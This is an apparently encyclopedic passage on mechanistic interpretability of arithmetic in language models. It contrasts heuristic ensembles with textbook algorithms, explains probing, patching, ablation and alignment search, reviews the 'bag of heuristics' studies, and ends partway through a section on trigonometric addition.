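# Heuristic ensembles mistaken for textbook algorithms in neural network interpretation

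## Algorithms, heuristics and the tests that tell them apart

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training sets the network's internal numbers, but nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Researchers therefore examine the network's parts, sometimes with the help of language models, and give each part or the whole network a label. A label is a name or short description of what the part or network computes, such as "adds by carrying" or "compares two numbers digit by digit".

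A label that names a textbook algorithm can be wrong even when the network's answers are right. Researchers have found large collections of narrow rules inside several language models that do arithmetic well. Each rule responds to some pattern in the input and adds a little weight to certain answers. Such a collection, called a heuristic ensemble, may give the same answers as the textbook procedure on every input that the labeller (the person or model who wrote the label) tried, but different answers on other inputs.

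### From prompt to answer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. Meta's Llama 3 8B has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000, so it splits the prompt "226 − 68 =" into four tokens. The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes what follows as a set of parallel streams, one per token position. At every layer, the network's components compute something from the current vector and add the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream.

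Attention heads move information from one position to another. Given "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", a well-studied type called an induction head matches the second "cat" to the first, picks up the word that came after it, and raises the probability of "sat". Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one position at a time. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, and each of them does something simple: it computes one number from the stream, its activation, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that number. The output of the whole MLP is the sum

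MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where aₙ is the activation of neuron n and vₙ is its fixed vector.

After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token, which should be 158 after "226 − 68 =". Because neurons add to a shared total, fifty neurons that each raise the logit of 158 slightly can have the same effect as one neuron that raises it a lot. A neuron's vector also changes the input to later layers. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods which convert a vector straight into logits miss this indirect effect.

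### Algorithms, lookup tables and heuristic ensembles

An algorithm is a fixed sequence of steps, with defined intermediate results, that gives the right answer on every input in its domain. One example is the school method for picking the larger of two numbers, which is to line up the decimal points, fill any gaps with zeros, and compare digits from left to right until two differ. The number with the higher digit there is larger. For 412 and 398, the method stops at the hundreds. For 9.11 and 9.9, it stops at the tenths, where 1 is less than 9, so 9.9 is larger.

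A lookup table stores individual inputs with their answers. To compare whole numbers from 0 to 999, it needs a million entries, one for each ordered pair, and it has no answer for any pair that includes 1,000. In *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an "Artificial Arithmetician" that records and plays back the fact that seven plus six is thirteen. If that record is deleted, the program cannot work the sum out again, and a human has to type it back in.

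A heuristic is a narrow rule that responds to a pattern and favours certain answers without solving the whole task. "More digits means larger" is right for all whole numbers of different lengths. It gives no answer for 412 and 398, and it is wrong about 9.11 and 9.9. But suppose a network combines it with three other rules and adds up their weights:

| Rule | Weight | 412 and 398 | 9.11 and 9.9 |
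|---|---|---|---|
| More digits | 8 | no effect | favours 9.11 |
| Higher hundreds digit | 4 | favours 412 | no effect |
| Higher tens digit | 2 | favours 398 | no effect |
| Higher units digit | 1 | favours 398 | no effect |
| Total | | 412 wins, 4 to 3 | 9.11 wins, 8 to 0 |

This invented ensemble is right about every pair of different whole numbers up to 999, because each digit rule outweighs all the rules for lower digits together. Someone who tested it only on such pairs would see a perfect score and might well write "compares digit by digit from the left". The label then predicts the wrong answer for 9.11 and 9.9. It also fails on 2,100 and 1,900, where the ensemble has no rule for thousands and picks 1,900. (One could fairly call the weighted sum an algorithm for numbers up to 999. It is just not the algorithm on the label.)

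Real ensembles have many more rules and less convenient weights. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) place Llama 3's arithmetic "somewhere in the middle" between a robust algorithm and memorised answers, and call it a "bag of heuristics". An ensemble handles inputs that never came up in training, so correct behaviour on new inputs rules out a lookup table but not an ensemble.

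### What an algorithm label claims

The label "compares digit by digit from the left" implies that the network's outputs are correct over the whole domain, including decimals. It also implies that the network contains an intermediate variable, here the first place at which the digits differ, and that it follows particular steps, in which the digits at that place decide the answer and later digits make no difference. The invented ensemble breaks this last condition even where its answers are right, because later digits change its margin. It favors 412 over 398 by 4 to 3 and over 300 by 7 to 0, though the school method stops at the hundreds both times.

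Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the same distinction using two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the network's outputs. It is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate stages also match the activations at the network's successive layers. They connect this to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis for information processing: what a system computes and why, which algorithm and representation it uses, and what physical medium it runs in. "Picks the larger number" can be a true description of an ensemble at the first level, but correct answers are weak evidence for "compares digit by digit", which is a claim about the algorithm.

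Suggestive names are part of the reason people slide from one level to the other. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that AI researchers named pieces of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". In a passage quoted in Mitchell (2021), *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, he wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He suggested renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone would still believe that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks, where calling a test "reading comprehension" can lead to headlines claiming that computers now read better than people.

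A circuit is a subset of a trained network's components that accounts for most of the network's behaviour on one task. McDermott's programmer chose a name before the code did much, whereas an interpreter names a circuit that already works, which makes the name more plausible and the mistake harder to notice. The same remedy applies. An interpreter can call the circuit G0034 and list what the experiments alone allow one to predict about it. Sharkey and colleagues think the field often skips this step. They write that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace" and warn that people project human concepts onto components that may be using unfamiliar ones. Labels for heuristics are open to the same objection. Nikankin and colleagues concede that they defined their categories of heuristic by patterns that humans can recognise.

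The obvious way to test the claim about outputs is to run the network on inputs the labeller did not see. These should include cases where the algorithm and its most likely rivals disagree. The single pair 9.11 and 9.9 would be much more informative than a thousand more pairs like 412 and 398. Testing claims about variables and steps requires experiments on the network's interior.

### Probes, patching and ablation

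A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and token position to predict which of 1,000 possible answers the network would give, and scored the probes on separate prompts. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does not represent the word. For example, a powerful enough probe could work out the position of the first differing digit from the digits themselves, whether or not the network ever does. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses.

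Activation patching tests for use. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the probability of "Paris" rises, that component carries information that matters to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues patched in a similar way between sums, for instance putting activations from "21 + 17 =" into a run on "226 − 68 =". They scored each component by

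E = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

Here r is the original answer (158), r′ is the answer to the other sum (38), and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the patch. The score rises when the patch makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues note that swapping one capital for another can locate whatever distinguishes Rome from Paris but will miss whatever encodes that the answer should be a city. A high score also isn't enough to establish what the component computes. In the invented ensemble, patching the hundreds rule would have a large effect, and a labeller who already believed the network used the school method would take this as confirmation of that method's decisive step.

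Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many inputs. If performance drops, the component was doing something useful. If performance doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because the component may matter only for some inputs. Without the units rule, for example, the ensemble still ranks 412 above 398, now by 4 to 2, and the damage appears only for pairs that differ only in their units digit, such as 412 and 418. Millière and Buckner add that networks tend to spread a concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several concepts, so removing a neuron disturbs more than the function under study. Sharkey and colleagues caution that ablation can also push the network into states that never arise in normal use.

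Researchers check a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it. The share of the network's performance that survives is the circuit's faithfulness, which Nikankin and colleagues compute as

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. NL(c) is its value with only the circuit c working, NL(M) is its value for the full model, and NL(∅) is its value with every component ablated. If these were 0.9, 1.0 and 0.4, faithfulness would be (0.9 − 0.4) / (1.0 − 0.4), or about 83%.

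This is faithfulness only in the behavioural sense, so a circuit that was one big lookup table could score 100%. Sharkey and colleagues also cite work by Joseph Miller and others, who found that the score depends on how the researcher carries out the ablation, and that a circuit can match the network's average performance on a task while matching it poorly on individual inputs. The second finding is a problem when testing a suspected heuristic ensemble, because an ensemble and an algorithm differ in how they handle individual inputs.

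### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test a prediction. The researcher writes down a candidate algorithm and chooses the part of the network that is supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables, a pairing called an alignment. The researcher then copies that part's activity from a run on a "source" input into a run on a "base" input, and makes the same swap in the algorithm to get the predicted output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the general theory of when a simple causal model counts as a summary of a complicated one.

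Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network computes logical AND from two inputs, each 0 or 1:

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where a positive number means "true"

Only the input (1, 1) gives a positive output, 0.08, so the network is right in all four cases. The candidate algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then combines them. If h₁ holds the first variable, copying it from the source input (1, 1) into the base input (0, 1) should change the network's output to "true", as it does in the algorithm. But combining h₁ from the source, 0.60, with h₂ from the base, 0.94, gives an output of −0.26, or "false", so the network fails the test.

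The alignment is at fault here, because the network has rotated its inputs by 20°, which spreads each variable over both neurons. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back gives x₁ and x₂ as the new coordinates, and swapping the first of these makes the network and the algorithm agree every time. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, looks for such rotations automatically. It keeps the network frozen and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent so that interchange interventions match the algorithm as often as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect the output. In the original method, the researcher had to choose the number of dimensions for each variable; *Interpretability at Scale* (2023)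 added that choice to the search.

DAS can support the claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, so that (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) both count as true. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. DAS aligned this algorithm with the network's first layer with 100% accuracy. A rival algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the end, would also solve the task perfectly, but it scored only about 50%, which is chance. These scores were measured on the data used to train the alignment, so they are weaker evidence about held-out inputs than they appear.

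In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an early language model, after further training to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS again reached 100%. The group then searched inside the subspace that supposedly held the entailment relation and found that it split, with up to 98% accuracy, into two parts that encoded the identities of the two words. At that point BERT had stored both words but had not yet computed the relation between them. The first test could not detect this because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so its perfect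 score did not justify the label "computes entailment".

Researchers can also use interchange interventions to test only the algorithms they have thought to propose. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network "what-then-where", and more than one algorithm may fit the same network. A flexible search may also find structure that the network does not use. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained random networks that performed at chance, accuracy did not change in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They were reassured that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure, but the result is also a reason to ask for a random-network baseline when someone reports a high score from a very wide layer. Researchers still dispute whether the patches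 that DAS learns can create illusory mechanisms in trained models. Sharkey and colleagues cite one group, led by Aleksandar Makelov, that argues they can, and another that contests the findings.

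## Two-number arithmetic as a collection of heuristic neurons

Nikankin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) began without a candidate algorithm. They located the neurons that a model's arithmetic depends on, then looked at what each one responds to. They found thousands of neurons that each follow a narrow rule, and took this "bag of heuristics" as evidence against an algorithm. Other groups have since found similar neurons, but it is much less clear whether these neurons rule out an algorithm.

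### Locating the arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models with no extra training on sums: Llama 3 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training sets), and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare sums such as "226 − 68 =", with no worked examples before them. Both operands (the numbers going in) lay between 0 and 300. The answer had to fit in one token, which meant a limit of 1,000 for the Llama models and 520 for the other two. Division ignored remainders, so the right answer to "45 ÷ 4 =" was 11. The models differed a lot in how often they were right:

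| Model | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Half of the permitted division prompts have the answer 0, which makes the two older models look better at division than they are. Most of the detailed results concern Llama 3 8B.

To find the model's arithmetic circuit, the group took 100 prompts per operator that the model answered correctly and patched in activity from other arithmetic problems, one component at a time. Only six attention heads were needed for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication took twenty. One head copies the first operand to the position of the "=" sign, another copies the second operand, and a third copies the operator.

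The MLPs mattered more than the attention heads. The first MLP adds information about single numbers. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8. The middle and later MLPs act at the "=" sign, where the heads bring the operands. With everything outside the circuit ablated, its faithfulness was 0.96 on average and 0.90 on multiplication.

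Linear probes could recover the answer accurately only at the "=" sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so the MLPs in the second half of the network seem to write it there. Patching the neurons of those MLPs one by one showed that few had much effect. For each of the four operators, the group then kept the 200 neurons with the largest effect in each layer, about 1.5% of the total and 3,200 over the 16 layers, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. The model could still do arithmetic. Of the neurons selected for at least one of two operators, on average 54% were selected for both.

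### What a neuron detects and what it promotes

Nikankin and colleagues, following earlier work by Mor Geva and others, treat each neuron as a small memory with a key and a value. The key is a fixed vector, and the more closely the residual stream matches it, the higher the neuron's activation. The value is another fixed vector, which the neuron adds to the stream.

The group recorded the neuron's activation for every pair of operands and plotted the results as a heat map to see what its key detects. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions whose answers lie between 150 and 180. To see what a value promotes, they converted it directly into logits. One neuron in a late layer responds to sums of around 250, and its ten highest logits are for the numbers 250 to 259. Another is active on subtractions with two equal operands and promotes 0 the most. A third, which matters for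 multiplication, responds to multiples of 13, although no school method for multiplication has a step that singles them out. The ten tokens it promotes most, including 585, 936 and 546, are all multiples of 13.

Nikankin and colleagues call all three direct heuristics because the activation depends on both operands and the value promotes answers that fit. In an indirect heuristic, the activation depends on only one operand, for example on one of its digits, and the promoted tokens often look arbitrary. The output of an indirect heuristic probably feeds into later neurons.

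After looking through many heat maps, the group defined five types of heuristic:

| Type | The neuron is active when |
|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the answer lies in some interval |
| Modulo | an operand or the answer leaves a given remainder, such as 2 on division by 5 |
| Pattern | an operand or the answer has certain digits in certain places |
| Identical operands | both operands are the same |
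| Multi-result (division only) | the answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

A program then matched neurons to rules by comparing two lists of prompts. For subtraction with operands up to 300, the rule "the answer lies between 150 and 180" covers 4,216 prompts, which form the first list. The second list holds the 4,216 prompts on which the neuron scores highest. For an indirect heuristic, the score is the neuron's activation. For a direct one, it is the activation multiplied by the logit that the neuron's value gives to the right answer, so a neuron that fires on the right prompts but promotes the wrong numbers scores low. If the lists share at least 60% of their prompts, the program labels the neuron with that rule. A neuron can get several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator got at least one.

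The group had no ground truth for these matches and picked the 60% threshold by estimating the errors by hand. The threshold is stricter for some rules than for others. Only about one subtraction prompt in eleven has an answer between 150 and 180, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.09 on that rule. But half of all sums are even, so an unrelated neuron would score 0.5 on "the answer is even". A neuron that fires on every sum ending in 8, and otherwise at random, would score about 0.56 on both "the answer is even" and "the answer leaves remainder 3 on division by 5". If it also fired slightly more often on other answers that fit one of these rules, it could pass the threshold and get that label.

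Some published labels look imprecise. One subtraction neuron is labeled "the answer is divisible by 8", but the ten tokens it promotes most, such as 192, 384 and 288, are all divisible by 16. The 91% is therefore good evidence that most of these neurons respond to some numerical regularity, but weaker evidence that each label describes the right one.

### How 226 − 68 comes out as 158

Suppose that three rules apply to "226 − 68 =": the answer lies between 150 and 180, it ends in 8, and it leaves remainder 2 on division by 3. Three numbers in the range end in 8, namely 158, 168 and 178. Their remainders on division by 3 are 2, 0 and 1, so only 158 satisfies all three rules. If each rule adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits it, the totals for a few candidates are:

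| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| 168 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| 151 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No single rule picks out 158, but adding the rules' contributions gives it the highest logit by a small margin. A model turns logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.7) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Among the numbers from 0 to 999, another 44 satisfy two of the rules and 373 satisfy one. Together these numbers receive most of the probability, and 158 gets only about 1%. If five neurons follow each rule instead of one, every +1 becomes +5, and the probability of 158 rises to 76%. With eight neurons per rule, it exceeds 98%.

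The weights here are invented, and the third rule may be the least realistic part. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later version with extra training to follow instructions. They gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100 and measured how much each neuron contributed to each answer. They then scored how well that contribution separates one group of sums, such as those ending in 7, from all other sums. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 or 1 is perfect. For each of the ten possible last digits, they found at least one neuron that scored 0.9 or above. They also found many neurons for the tens digit, with noisier patterns. For remainders on division by 3, 7 or 9, every neuron scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Besides the last digit, the only remainders with clear neurons were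 those on division by 2 and by 5, with one neuron each, and the last digit determines both of these remainders.

Arora and colleagues tested addition on a smaller range of numbers, so a neuron for remainders of 3 might still contribute to a subtraction like 226 − 68. But a neuron for "the tens digit is 5" would work equally well in the example, since it also leaves only 158, and there is better evidence for neurons of that kind.

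### Removing heuristics

If the labels are right, removing the neurons for one heuristic should lower accuracy more on the prompts that heuristic covers than on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues set all of a heuristic's neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that the heuristic covers and 100 that it doesn't. For example, the heuristic "the first operand is even" covers 226 − 68. On average, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points from 95% on the covered prompts, and by less on the others.

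So two-thirds of the covered sums still came out right. The group's explanation is that several heuristics support each answer, so the others can make up for a missing one, and that some neurons don't fire on prompts their labels cover. Those neurons' labels are therefore too broad. A neuron labelled "the first operand is even" that doesn't fire for 226 follows some narrower rule, which nobody has identified.

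In a second experiment, the group listed the heuristics that should apply to each arithmetic problem, given its operands and correct answer, and ablated the neurons that best matched them. As a control, they ablated the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. The targeted ablation hurt performance far more in both the small and large Llama models.

This result is good evidence for the labels, since they predict which neurons matter for which sums. It is weaker evidence for the larger claim that independent rules do all the arithmetic. The matching program had already selected direct heuristics because they promote the right answer on the prompts they cover. Removing neurons that promote 158 on "226 − 68 =" will make 158 less likely whether those neurons form a loose collection or the last stage of an organised procedure. The labels were also based on the neurons' behaviour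 over the whole grid of operands up to 300, so the knockout prompts were not held-out inputs.

### Wrong answers, and how the heuristics develop

Llama 3 8B gets 16% of the multiplications wrong. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for its mistakes. Too few heuristics might apply to the problems it fails on, or the heuristics that apply might promote the right answer too weakly. They compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which is evidence against the first explanation. On those prompts, the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker, which is consistent with the second.

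That difference was slight, and the measurement covers only the logit of the correct answer. In the example above, the model outputs 158 because 158 has a higher total than any other number. The model could also get a sum wrong because the heuristics raise the logit of a wrong answer too much, and the correct answer's logit alone would not show that.

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the model first learns a different mechanism that the heuristics later replace. They repeated the analysis on training snapshots published by Pythia's developers, at intervals of 10,000 steps from step 23,000 (the earliest snapshot with good arithmetic) to the end of training at step 143,000. The final heuristics emerged gradually. In each earlier snapshot, the neurons that already had their final role accounted on average for 79% of the contribution of all the heuristic neurons. At every stage, ablating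 25 neurons per layer from the heuristics that applied to a sum brought accuracy close to zero.

On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues argue that this makes "the existence of another algorithm-based mechanism unlikely". But Pythia answers only 4% of subtractions and 30% of additions correctly, so the absence of algorithms in Pythia is unsurprising and is weak evidence about Llama 3.

### Does "no algorithm" follow?

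The experiments count against a lookup table, because a typical heuristic neuron is active on thousands of different sums. They also don't support labels such as "subtracts in columns and borrows". But several gaps remain between these results and the conclusion that the model uses no algorithm.

The label "fires when the answer ends in 8" describes when a neuron is active but doesn't explain how the network got that far. For the neuron to fire on 226 − 68, the network must already have worked out the last digit of the answer, or something close to it. Indirect heuristics presumably explain part of this, but Nikankin and colleagues did not trace how one neuron's output feeds the next. Other accounts try to explain the missing steps. Some propose that the network represents numbers as waves or as points on a helix. Others propose separate pathways for the rough size and the last digit, which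 researchers at Anthropic reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A sum of coarse rules can also be an algorithm, like the invented ensemble for comparing numbers up to 999. The 226 − 68 example is close to the Chinese remainder theorem, a standard result in number theory, which implies that a number's remainders on division by 10 and by 3 determine it uniquely within any 30 consecutive numbers. A network with enough reliable rules of this kind to cover every case would have a systematic method that always works. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that small networks trained on addition with wrap-around, as on a clock face, do something like this. Each neuron responds to a coarse group of answers, and the right answer always gets the highest total. Llama 3 makes mistakes, so its set of rules falls short of that, but the difference may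 be one of degree.

The heuristics may also be pieces of a larger structure. Nikankin and colleagues never tested for a column method with interchange interventions. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) ran nearly this test on Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2. They looked for groups of neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column (units, tens or hundreds) and swapped one group's activity at a time between two sums. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If a separate group handles the units, copying its activity from the second sum into the first should change the first answer to 573.

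Swapping the hundreds group in Llama 3 8B changed the answer to exactly the predicted number in 68.5% of additions, compared with 51% for the units group and 33% for the tens. In Llama 3 70B the rates were only 33.5%, 24% and 15%. The groups were also very large. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60.3% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of them, compared with 1.5% in the earlier circuit. Even so, if the network holds each digit of the answer as a separate variable, one would expect a swap to change one digit and leave the others alone, and there is no reason to expect this from a collection of unrelated rules.

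Baeumel and colleagues then looked at individual neurons in these groups and found familiar heuristics. The units group contained a neuron for even answers, and the hundreds group contained one for answers from 900 to 999. The researchers suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit-by-digit circuits, though they call this part of their work preliminary. The neuron in the hundreds group can be described as detecting that "the answer lies between 900 and 999", which sounds like one rule of thumb among many, or that "the hundreds digit is 9", which sounds like a step in column addition. These descriptions are equivalent for three-digit answers, so no experiment on that neuron alone, using only such answers, could decide between them.

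The digit groups aren't enough to establish column addition either. The main experiments used only sums that need no carrying. For these, column addition is three separate one-digit additions, so three small lookup tables would pass the same test.

The choice of prompts also limits the conclusion. Nikankin and colleagues searched for the circuit only on sums that the model got right, so they could have missed a second mechanism used on harder sums. They used models that treat 226 as one token, and they note that human methods rely on splitting numbers into digits, so a model with one token per digit might give a different result. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which applies the bag-of-heuristics idea to a different task, adds that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

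So the evidence supports the label "heuristic ensemble" only for the last stage of Llama 3's arithmetic, where the contributions of many neurons combine to produce the answer.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A neuron's label based on prompts like "226 − 68 =" should still hold when the same subtraction appears in a word problem or Python code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), using Llama 3 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. They wrote each arithmetic problem in symbols, as a word problem and as Python code, and structured every prompt so that the answer was a single token at the end.

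Multiplication accuracy varied widely with the format of the problem. Llama 3 8B got 75.4% of multiplications right in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in word problems. The smallest model got 21.0%, 73.3% and 48.2%. A program with a working multiplication routine could still fail on word problems by misreading them, but a bare "a × b =" leaves very little to misread. The smallest model's method of multiplying therefore seems to depend on the format.

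For each format, the group ranked the neurons in the later layers by patching and then looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest for roughly the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as they included more, so the formats seem to share a core set of neurons while each also uses some of its own. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLPs preserved most of the model's performance if the group kept enough of them, and removing them ruined it. Both tests left the attention heads and the earlier layers intact.

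Naganna and colleagues took arithmetic problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that failures come mostly from different activity in the same circuit rather than from a different circuit.

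The transplant doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it copies activity from the final position in the later layers, where the answer is already forming. A neuron that promotes 158 in the successful run will promote 158 wherever someone pastes its activation. The repair therefore shows that the formats share an output stage, but not whether the model reached the answer in the same way each time.

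Comparing labels is more directly useful because it tests a label on a new kind of input. Naganna and colleagues ran the matching program from the earlier study on the shared neurons, separately for each format, and compared the types it assigned. A neuron often has several types, and the full set was the same in all three formats for 53.9% of neurons in addition but only 20.1% in multiplication. The average over the four operators was 30.6%. In Llama 3.2 1B, the figure for subtraction was 7.9%.

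A complete match is a strict requirement, and partial agreement was much higher. For two formats, the types a neuron had in both made up on average 75% of the types it had in either. This figure and the rate of complete matches are both far above what the group got by shuffling the labels at random. But the abstract describes the shared neurons as "consistently" belonging to the same heuristic families, which is generous. Someone who labelled a neuron from symbolic sums would usually be partly right about its behaviour in code, but would have the full set of types right in all three formats less than a third of the time. The comparison also concerns broad types such as "answer range", so two formats could agree on the type and still differ on the range.

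### Newer models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters that had to answer in one step, with no written working. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?* that commercial systems now often use a tool for larger calculations. The available tests on newer models mostly examine their mistakes rather than their neurons.

Bolton and colleagues gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, and had them answer directly. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) in 92.7% of cases, compared with 44.4% for random errors. A carrying error typically changes a digit by one, which flips its parity. The pattern therefore looks more like the result of good information about size and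 parity but poor information about the exact digit.

A heuristic ensemble with strong range and parity neurons would make such mistakes, but so would other mechanisms, and Bolton and colleagues connect the pattern to wave-like representations of numbers. The effect is also far from universal. Qwen3.5-0.8B was more accurate overall, at 60.8%, but kept the parity of the tens digit only 69.5% of the time, and the Llama and Gemma models kept it no more often than chance. In the highest columns of long products, most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one.

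*Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* reaches a similar conclusion to Nikankin and colleagues by studying how models learn to multiply longer numbers. Models quickly learn the first and last digits of the product, which they can predict from only a few input digits, but struggle with the middle ones. This suggests that they learn simple shortcuts first and more complicated ones later, without ever learning the general method.

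*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives suggestive evidence about how a larger commercial model adds. It proposes a formula for how accuracy should fall as the numbers get longer, assuming that a model's effective procedure stays the same at every length. DeepSeek and Google's Flash model fit the formula, but Gemini Pro did not. The proposed explanation is that Gemini Pro may use different algorithms for different lengths. When prompted to split the numbers into digits and follow a set procedure, writing out every step, Gemini Pro made errors that did fit the formula. If that explanation is right, a single label would not cover all of Gemini Pro's addition, and each label would have to specify the lengths and prompts it applies to.

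## Addition described as trigonometry

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B arrange numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, a method known as the Clock. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B are also among the models in which Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics. The name "Clock" comes from research on much smaller networks, and researchers now disagree about whether it fits even those.

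### The Clock in a one-layer transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which wraps round at a fixed number called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Their modulus was 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. They trained the network on 30% of these pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too.

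They found that the network turns each number into an angle. For modulus P, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w is 360°/P times a whole number k, the frequency. The network stores the cosine and sine of wa and wb, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

A third identity then gives a score for every candidate answer c:

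cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) × cos wc + sin w(a + b) × sin wc

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For 10 + 3 with modulus 12 and k = 1, each number is worth 30°, so 10 sits at 300° (cosine 0.5, sine −0.87) and 3 sits at 90° (cosine 0, sine 1). The first two identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is 30°, the angle for 1. The candidate 1 scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 both score 0.87, only 0.13 less. Adding the scores for a second frequency, k = 5, widens the gap. The right answer then totals 2, its neighbours total 0, and the best wrong answers (3 and 11) total 1.

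With modulus 113 and k = 1, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, so a single frequency would barely distinguish the right answer from them. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would total 5 and its neighbours about −2.

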